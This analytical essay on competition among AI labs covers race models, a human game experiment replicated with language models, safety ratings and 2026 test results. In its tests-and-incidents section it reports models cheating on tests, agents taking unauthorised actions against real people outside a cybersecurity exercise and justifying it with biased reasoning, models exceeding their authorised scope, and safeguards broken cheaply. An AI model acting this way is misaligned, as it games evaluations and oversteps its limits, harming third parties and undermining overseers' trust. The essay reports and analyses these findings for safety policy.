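Two firms each decide whether to deploy now or later. A firm that waits can test its system privately, but the tests may miss a danger that deployment would reveal. If a deployed system proves unsafe, its firm pays for part of the damage and withdraws it. If it proves safe, the firm keeps more than half the market when its competitor arrives later. The two systems may share flaws, since developers build them by similar methods.

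This example uses their payoffs with invented numbers. The two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 20% chance that they are unsafe. A safe system earns 1 per period from the whole market, an unsafe one costs 5 in liability, and firms that deploy together split both the earnings and the liability. Deploying for one period has an expected value of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so a firm would do it only to learn something or to gain a lead.

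Suppose first that private tests detect every danger. If both firms wait, each has an expected payoff of 0.4. If the rival deploys while the careful lab waits, its expected payoff depends on how much of the market it would later keep. At 90%, the payoff is 0.52, so the rival deploys. At 60%, it is 0.28, so the rival waits. At 70%, the rival does whatever the careful lab does.

Now suppose that private tests detect nothing. If both firms wait, they learn nothing and earn nothing. So a rival that expects to keep 60% of the market deploys if the careful lab waits. But if the careful lab deploys, the rival waits, because it can learn whether the technology is safe without deploying it first.

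| Share the early firm keeps | Tests detect every danger | Tests detect nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 62.5% | Rival waits whatever the careful lab does | Rival does the opposite of the careful lab |
| 62.5% to 75% | Rival does the same as the careful lab | Rival deploys whatever the careful lab does |
| Above 75% | Rival deploys whatever the careful lab does | Rival deploys whatever the careful lab does |

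In this example, one lab's restraint leads its rival to hold back only when early deployment gives a moderate advantage and private testing works well. Better tests can therefore change how a rival responds to a careful lab, even if the rival cares no more about the public than before. A lab that develops a good test and shares it may do more to get its rival to wait too than a lab that only waits.

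Choi and colleagues use the term "race to the bottom" for the case where both firms deploy although they would jointly do better to wait. When it is stable for both firms to wait and also stable for both to deploy, as in the middle row with perfect tests, they attribute the race to fear of missing out. They also find the opposite failure, in which firms wait too long because each hopes the other will take the risk. If liability in the example were 7 instead of 5 and tests detected nothing, a firm that would keep 60% of the market would lose 0.12 by deploying alone. Neither would deploy, although each would earn 0.1 if both did.

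In the general results, as the probability that a system is unsafe rises, firms first race to the bottom, then wait too long, and finally stay out, which is the right choice at that level of risk. A race is more likely when the firms' technologies are more similar, because a firm that finds its own system safe can then expect its competitor's to be safe too, and so has more to gain from arriving first.

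The waiting firm in this model loses nothing when the other firm's system fails. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty product, but a catastrophe would harm the waiting firm too, and it might leave nobody able to withdraw the system. The model is therefore a better guide to how rivals respond when a lab delays an ordinary release than when it delays a system it thinks could cause a catastrophe.

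### An experiment with people

The models give different results partly because each uses a different rule for how competitors respond. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people actually choose. The experimenters recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies developing a technology.

In each round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more in that round. Players could see each other's past choices and progress. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

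Only the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development.

Players had a very strong incentive to take a little risk. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a game, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 points each. If one of them chose unsafe development once, that player would finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. Even with the maximum chance of a setback set at 90%, that player's chance of one would be only 10%, and they could expect 99 points.

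From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the experimenters had predicted less unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, and they found no difference. They had also expected players' general attitude to risk to matter, and it didn't. (They added the 10% version after seeing the first results.)

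The opponent's last move predicted players' choices much better. In an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one. If rivals in a real race reacted this way, a lab that chose the safe option would make its rival more likely to do the same.

The experimenters chose the analysis behind that estimate after their predictions had failed, and the estimate depends on the method. Among players whose own last move was safe, the odds were 1.9 times as high in the fuller version of the same analysis. In the regression the experimenters had planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs playing more dangerously throughout, the figure was about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent reaction may therefore reflect how the whole match was going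 rather than a response to one move.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. In one of the two most complete analyses, when both players had last chosen safe development, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, which was barely significant (p = 0.048). In the other, which left out players' first-round choices, the effect was slightly smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play, and simpler analyses showed the same tendency.

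The results conflict partly because unsafe choices put players ahead. Players who prefer speed are often in the lead and often choose unsafe development again, which hides any tendency for a lead to make players more careful. That tendency looked stronger after accounting for players' first choices, which partly reveal their preference for speed. The data are compatible with a real fear of falling behind, but they don't measure it well enough to show how much less careful a rival would become if it were losing.

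### The same game played by language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game against copies of themselves. Both researchers who ran the human experiment also worked on this study. The main comparison is between 420 sequences of play from seven models (60 each) and 340 from the human players.

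Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of choices differed from people's and were hard to sort into any common pattern.

The models also differed in what predicted their choices. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each group's decisions and measured how much its predictions relied on each piece of information. The opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the total for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, for which the gap between the players mattered most.

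The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 43%, but this probably doesn't reflect a strong reaction to the opponent. The model nearly always chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was low and safe development when it was high. Since it was playing against a copy of itself, the opponent's last move mostly revealed the risk level, which the model already knew.

Small changes in the instructions could affect a model's choices more than anything that happened in the race. When Pham and colleagues told models that the company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very unwilling, they chose unsafe development 50 to 98 percentage points more often, depending on the model. In races with three to five players and no such description, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. With a risk-loving executive, the pattern reversed, to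 50% when it was last and 63% when it was leading, perhaps because the copies that chose unsafe development most often had moved into the lead.

Adding competitors had no consistent effect either. GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe play was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. Larger groups also had different payoffs and longer instructions, so these figures are a poor test of theories that predict competitors race harder when there are more of them.

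It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new position after a move only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may have done better. Still, a researcher using these models to forecast how labs would respond to a pause could get nearly any answer by choosing the model and the wording.

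### From players to companies

The human experiment is more useful because people run AI companies and watch their competitors. But the game differs from the industry in ways that affect the result.

In the experiment, any lead wins the whole prize. In Emery and colleagues' terms, this is the most decisive kind of race, and they find that it makes cutting corners most tempting. A company that finishes second can still have customers, so unsafe development probably looks more attractive in the experiment than it would be in many real markets.

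A setback also harms only the winner, so players' only reason to fear an opponent's unsafe choice was that they might lose the prize. The game therefore leaves out the shared danger that makes Fudenberg and Koh's firms willing to pace themselves together. If the danger had been shared, players might have shown more restraint or relied on their opponents to show it.

Players saw every move as soon as both had chosen, whereas a lab may not learn for months that a competitor has slowed down. The players couldn't talk or make promises. They were about 28 years old on average, could earn a bonus of at most £5, and didn't have to answer to investors if they lost. A board with weeks to decide might react less to a competitor's last move than a player with two minutes. It might also react more, if its members expected to lose their jobs for falling behind.

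Most importantly, players chose for themselves when to slow down, so a player's safe move might follow an opponent's because both were reacting to the state of the race. A better test would pair people with a computer opponent that switched to safe development at random moments, both when it was ahead and when it was behind. Random timing would separate the response to the switch from the response to everything else in the match, and testing both positions would help distinguish the theories, which predict different responses depending on whether the opponent is ahead or behind.

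### What rivals did in 2026

Some labs held back in 2026. Their rivals' behavior is weak evidence of how real companies respond, because each lab acted for several reasons and outsiders could see only part of what it did.

Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model is the closest thing to a test of how rivals respond when a leader slows down. Amodei estimates that the company lost much of its lead as a result, which implies that rivals kept advancing. That is consistent with the prediction that a laggard keeps racing when the leader slows down, but it is equally consistent with rivals ignoring the decision. They may have just finished work they had already started. Holding back a release also doesn't necessarily slow a lab's internal research, so there may have been no slowdown for rivals to respond to. The estimate also comes from Amodei himself, and it supports his case for limits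 that bind every company.

Rivals were more willing to match a safety measure. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators is the clearest case of one lab following another, and it supports the idea of a race to the top, at least for measures that barely slow a lab down. But OpenAI had its own reason to accept closer scrutiny, because its agents had recently attacked outside computer systems. Both companies were responding to that incident as well as to each other, and promising to admit evaluators is easier than following through.

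Anthropic's postponement of its next main training run is even harder to use as evidence of how rivals respond. To match it, a rival would have had to delay a run whose date it had probably never published, and outsiders could not have told whether the delay was a response or was caused by a chip shortage or a technical problem. A rival's product launch in the same weeks would also be little evidence of a response, since companies prepare launches long in advance. One would need to know what launch date the rival had planned before Anthropic slowed down.

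All six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence were responding to the president, who signed it with them, though they also seem to have been matching each other. According to Gan, the accord doesn't require the companies to publish their audit results, so it does little to help one lab check whether another has become more careful. It does commit them to meet regularly to set safety standards. If competition law allowed it, a lab that wanted to slow down could use those meetings to ask whether others would follow.

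These cases suggest that rivals copy oversight more readily than delay, as one would expect if they fear falling behind. The cases don't show whether any lab changed its research speed because another had slowed. The embedded evaluators could provide better evidence if the labs let them publish how much compute went into capability research each month. Those figures would show whether a drop at one lab was followed by a drop at another, which can't be seen from launches and promises.

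## Whether the careful lab is in fact safer

A careful lab's effect on the pace of the race depends on how rivals respond, and its effect on the danger also depends on the safety gap g. In the race illustration with one rival and k = 0.0005, the lab has reason to outrun its rival only if g is above 5 percentage points, but nobody has measured g for real labs. Anyone who backs a lab because it seems the safest is betting that the gap is large, and may do harm even if the lab is slightly more careful than the others.

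### Backing the careful developer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens when someone makes computing power cheaper for one developer than for its competitors. A cloud company could do this with a discount, and an investor does something similar by giving a lab money for chips.

Each developer in the model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its safety level is the odds that its system causes no disaster, so a level of 4 means that the system is safe four times out of five. Compute used for safety improves these odds, while better performance usually worsens them, because a more powerful system is harder to make safe. The winner gets the prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets it and every developer suffers a loss.

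Cheaper compute for everyone can make the race safer or more dangerous. In one example, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them. If a 1% gain in performance lowers the odds of safety by 0.5%, doubling the compute in both uses raises those odds by 19%. If a 1% gain lowers them by 1.5%, the same doubling lowers them by 16%, and a higher price for compute would make the race safer.

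In this model, a large enough subsidy to one developer always brings the probability of disaster close to zero, even if that developer is no more careful than the rest. As its compute becomes almost free, its competitors can't keep up, so it can win comfortably and spend heavily on safety. But the model assumes a fixed prize. Jensen and colleagues warn that the result may fail if developers also gain from building more advanced AI sooner, because the subsidised developer would then have a reason to hurry even without competition.

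### When a little more care isn't enough

In practice, support for a lab is rarely large enough to end the competition. Jensen and colleagues therefore also consider a smaller subsidy, which halves one developer's compute price, and ask which of two developers should receive it.

They call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive to achieve. In their main example, the safety-conscious developer is right and its competitor underestimates the work involved. If the competitor thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidising the careful developer is better. If the two disagree only moderately, subsidising the careful developer often makes a disaster more likely, and subsidising the overconfident one can be better.

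This can happen because the unsubsidised competitor cuts corners on safety to keep up. An invented example shows why the size of the safety gap between the two developers matters. The careful developer's system has a 90% chance of being safe, and a subsidy raises that developer's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. In response, the competitor lets its own system's chance of being safe fall by 10 percentage points.

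| Competitor's safety before the subsidy | Probability of no disaster if only the winner's system is dangerous | Probability of no disaster if both systems are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Rises from 70% to 80% | Falls from 45% to 36% |
| 85% | Falls from 87.5% to 87% | Falls from 76.5% to 67.5% |

In the middle column, the subsidy helps against a careless competitor because the careful developer wins more often. If the competitor is nearly as safe, it matters less who wins, and the harm from the competitor's reduced safety effort outweighs the benefit. In the last column, each system can cause a disaster whether or not its developer wins, so the competitor's system remains dangerous even if the careful developer wins. Jensen and colleagues likewise find that the case for subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer holds only if the danger comes from the winner alone.

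They also try a second definition, in which the careful developer is the one that considers a disaster worse. This is closer to a safety-motivated lab with a large D, and the results are less favourable to that lab. Under many of their assumptions, it is better to subsidise the developer that fears disaster less. That developer reacts more strongly to competition, so it takes less care if its rival gets the subsidy and more care if the subsidy gives it a lead. The more fearful developer gives up less safety when it falls behind.

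In one example, the careful developer considers a disaster twice as costly as its competitor does, yet the subsidy does more good if it goes to the competitor, however steep the trade-off between safety and performance. When Jensen and colleagues make safety ten times easier to produce and performance twice as hard, the subsidy does more good if it goes to the careful developer, provided the trade-off is steep.

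These findings come from computer calculations under many combinations of assumptions, not from proofs. In the model, developers choose their spending only once, and all of them want the prize. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer that cared only about safety would behave differently. Still, the model gives a backer good reason to ask how much safer a lab is, and in what sense, before helping it.

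### Independent ratings

The broadest comparison of AI companies' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators cover topics such as tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they thought best, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table compares the results with those of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the previous July.

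| Company | Overall score, July 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Existential safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F |

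Anthropic scored highest in both editions. Its lead over OpenAI shrank from 0.54 points to 0.38, while its lead over xAI grew from 1.41 to 2.01, although the indicators changed somewhat between editions. If these scores tracked the danger each lab poses, Anthropic would have a much better reason to race against xAI than against OpenAI.

Existential safety, the area most relevant to catastrophe, covers a company's plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same poor grade in this area. Anthropic's largest leads over OpenAI were in governance, current harms and disclosure. Good governance may help a company make better decisions in a crisis, but it is only indirect evidence about whether the company's most advanced system will be safe.

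The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public information and couldn't verify what companies said about themselves. It acknowledges that a secretive company is hard to tell from a careless one. Only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire.

Anthropic does less well in a rating of disclosure alone. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, IBM scored 95 out of 100 and xAI scored 14. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were all in the middle of the ranking, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

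### Tests and incidents

Testing the models avoids some of the problems of grading documents. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported how often five models broke the rules of a cybersecurity test to reach their goal. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for 475 runs of each model. OpenAI's three models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1%.

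The averages are 12.7% for OpenAI and about 8.5% for Anthropic. If the runs were independent, a difference that large would be unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's worse one is small enough to be due to chance.

Later that month, AISI ran a different cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 of those runs in which agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Nine were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), so this time Anthropic's model did much worse.

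Those percentages also need to be read with caution. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs its instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. Some agents also reused what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI (2026) investigated the incident as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model didn't reliably act as intended or respect its limits. Mythos 5 continued its unauthorised actions even when testers told it the targets were real, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. It also used biased reasoning more often than Anthropic's less capable models did to justify carrying on. A lab's newer models can therefore be more dangerous than its older ones even if its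 methods and intentions stay the same, which is a problem for a lab that wants to be both the safest and the most advanced.

The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Meta, Google and China's Moonshot AI have also disclosed rogue or undesired behavior by their agents in 2026. In some of the year's incidents, agents accessed outside systems without permission. This is strong evidence that no leading lab can yet guarantee that its agents will stay within their limits, but much weaker evidence about which lab is safest.

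By late 2026 newer models had changed the order again. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

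| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cheating on cybersecurity tasks, July 2026 | 7.8–9.1% | 11.4–14.1% | – |
| AISI, runs with unauthorised actions, July 2026 | 21% | 3% | – |
| Gray Swan, cheating on ordinary tasks, late 2026 | 4.1% | 0.8–1.1% | 8.0–62.8% |

Google's models differ from one another more than Anthropic's differ from OpenAI's. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But two other Google models had the best results when Gray Swan tested resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against them only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A single safety score for a whole lab makes little sense when its models vary this much.

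Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also tests.

The evidence that xAI trails the two top-rated labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, is more consistent than the evidence for ranking those two, whose order depends on the test and the month. The research organisation FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that under identical conditions the safeguards of an Anthropic and an OpenAI model held, while those of an xAI and a Google model were each broken for under $300. xAI also did badly in the Future of Life Institute's ratings and Gray Swan's test of cheating.

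Outside testers also need the labs' cooperation. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports in September 2026 that neither company would give AISI access to its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Both companies also promised that month to admit outside evaluators. They may have had reasons other than secrecy, but outsiders have less reason to trust the results when a lab chooses its examiners.

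### Why these figures don't reveal the safety gap

The race illustration requires a difference in the probability of disaster, and there is no known way to convert a lead of 0.38 grade points, or a few percentage points less cheating, into one. The same lead would be consistent with a safety gap of 10 percentage points, which favours racing when k = 0.0005, or a gap of 0.1 percentage points, which doesn't.

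Incident counts also depend on how hard people look. If one lab detects and reports 8 of 10 cases of misbehavior by its agents, and another reports 6 of 30, the second appears safer despite having three times as many failures. AISI discovered the July incident because its own security team noticed unusual traffic, and it was one of two outside testers to report such cases on the same day in August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A lab whose models never go to outside testers has fewer chances to appear in the count.

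The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence about which lab is safer. If one lab had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another had a 5% chance, the first would go three years without causing one 97% of the time and the second 86% of the time. An observer who initially thought a given lab was equally likely to be either one should, after three years without a catastrophe, put the chance that it is the 1% lab at only 53%.

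Small failures might still predict large ones, since an agent that ignores limits to pass a test may also ignore them when more is at stake. Dismissing the incidents would therefore be foolish. But a very capable system might behave well in almost every test and fail only in a situation nobody thought to try. AISI couldn't establish how far its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, which makes it harder to predict what they would do elsewhere.

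The safety gap that matters also concerns systems that don't exist yet. It is the difference between the risk of disaster if one lab wins the race and the risk if another does, perhaps with methods that neither has today. Leading labs share many techniques, so they might also share the flaw that causes a disaster. In that case, the safest lab could be better than its rivals at everything testers can now measure and still have a safety gap close to zero.

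### What a lab gives up

Even a lab with safer systems may not act on its stated objective. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that reassuring safety statements from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match how the companies did business or lobbied. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

Economists often infer what people value from what they are willing to give up. If a lab gives up money to make a disaster less likely, its choice implies a minimum for D, the loss it assigns to a disaster:

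D ≥ (cost of the sacrifice − private benefit to the lab) / (reduction in the probability of disaster)

If a lab accepts a delay that costs $1 billion, brings it no other benefit and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, then D is at least $1 trillion. If the lab expects the delay to lower the probability by 1 percentage point, the minimum falls to $100 billion. An outsider might estimate the cost, but the expected reduction is the lab's private opinion. A lab that gives up a lot may therefore care a great deal about catastrophe, or care moderately and think its action will be very effective.

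Speed is an even worse guide, since a total-harm lab can run as fast as a profit-seeker or faster. It also gives up so little profit that an auditor with perfect accounts could easily miss the difference. In the race illustration with g = 0.10 and D at ten times the prize, its expected profit is 24.5 when k is 0.0005 and 24 when k is 0.002, compared with 25 if it cared only about profit.

Delayed releases are the most visible sacrifice, but a lab doesn't always choose them. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked it to. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Neither restriction shows how much weight the company itself puts on risk.

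OpenAI's decision to shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, since the company acted on its own tests. Reuters reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17, so the company went without a new flagship for between two and seven weeks. Any business might accept that delay to avoid selling customers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

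A lab can release new products during a slowdown and still be acting in good faith. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points out that the labs kept launching products in early October, after their chief executives had endorsed a slower race. One was Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic said cost about 75% less to run than its predecessor. A cheaper small model can increase sales without advancing the frontier, so releasing one is compatible with restraint in research.

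Anthropic gave up revenue when it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. It was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The refusal is evidence that the company will give up some revenue for its principles, but it doesn't show how much the company would give up to avoid an accident with a much more capable system. Amodei later conceded that he didn't know how the system had been used in connection with a deadly military strike, so the company's limits on military use don't prove that it oversees that use closely.

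The share of compute used for safety research would be a more direct measure, because a chip used for that research can't train a more capable model at the same time. None of the institute's 37 indicators measures this share. Even if labs published it, they could include work that makes a model more reliable and therefore easier to sell, so an auditor would have to know what the compute was used for.

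### The same sacrifices for profit

A profit-seeking lab also has reasons to take care. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, developers invest in some safety even if the prize is all they would lose in a disaster, because a winner whose system fails gets no reward. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) says that customers or the fear of expensive regulation may make safety profitable, but that fierce competition can distort that calculation.

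Lawsuits add to the incentive, because a company that expects to pay damages will spend money to avoid more of them. OpenAI and Google face claims that their chatbots contributed to users' deaths. A reputation for safety can also attract business customers and researchers. If these benefits cover the whole cost of a delay, the minimum D in the formula above is zero, and the delay is not evidence of a safety motive.

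Legal liability and the risk of losing customers give a company the weakest incentives to prevent the worst disasters. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that in court, so its owners lose no more from a disaster that does $10 trillion of harm than from one that does $1 trillion. Customers can't switch to a competitor after a catastrophe that has destroyed the market. A profit-seeking lab may therefore match a safety-motivated lab's care over everyday harms but neglect catastrophic risks.

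The most informative sacrifices would address those dangers and bring the lab little credit, but outsiders are also least likely to learn of them. For example, a lab could slow internal research that customers never see, or give a competitor a valuable safety method without publicity.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter, which Felstead quotes, OpenAI once promised a much larger sacrifice. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of development could become a race without enough time for safety.

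This clause comes close to stating a total-harm objective. A lab with an own-harm objective might stop to avoid causing a disaster itself, but it would have no reason to help anyone else succeed. The clause treats a good outcome from another lab's system as a success for OpenAI too.

In the race illustration, the clause goes further than a total-harm lab with a profit motive would. If the other project is equally safe (g = 0), such a lab still wants the prize, and with D = 1,000 and k = 0.002 it runs at a third of its rival's speed. A lab stops completely only if it has no interest in the prize.

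Whether OpenAI would make a disaster less likely by stopping to help another project depends on who else is racing. If its help put that project so far ahead that the others gave up, it would act like the very large subsidy in the model by Jensen and colleagues. If several strong competitors remained, the help might be more like the smaller subsidy, which leads competitors to cut corners.

OpenAI doesn't appear ever to have applied the clause, and it was still releasing models that competed with Anthropic's in November 2026. That alone doesn't prove that it broke the promise, because it might not consider any competitor safe enough or close enough to AGI. But OpenAI is judging its own rivals, and the saviour premium is largest for a lab with a low opinion of the others. Such a lab would never find a project that met the condition, even if it had made the promise sincerely.

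Competition law might also be an obstacle. A lab can leave a race on its own, but an agreement in which one company stops competing and helps another could raise the concerns about restricted output and divided markets that Felstead examines. He proposes legal protection for labs that cooperate on safety. OpenAI could make its promise easier to test by naming an outside body to decide when a rival project qualifies.
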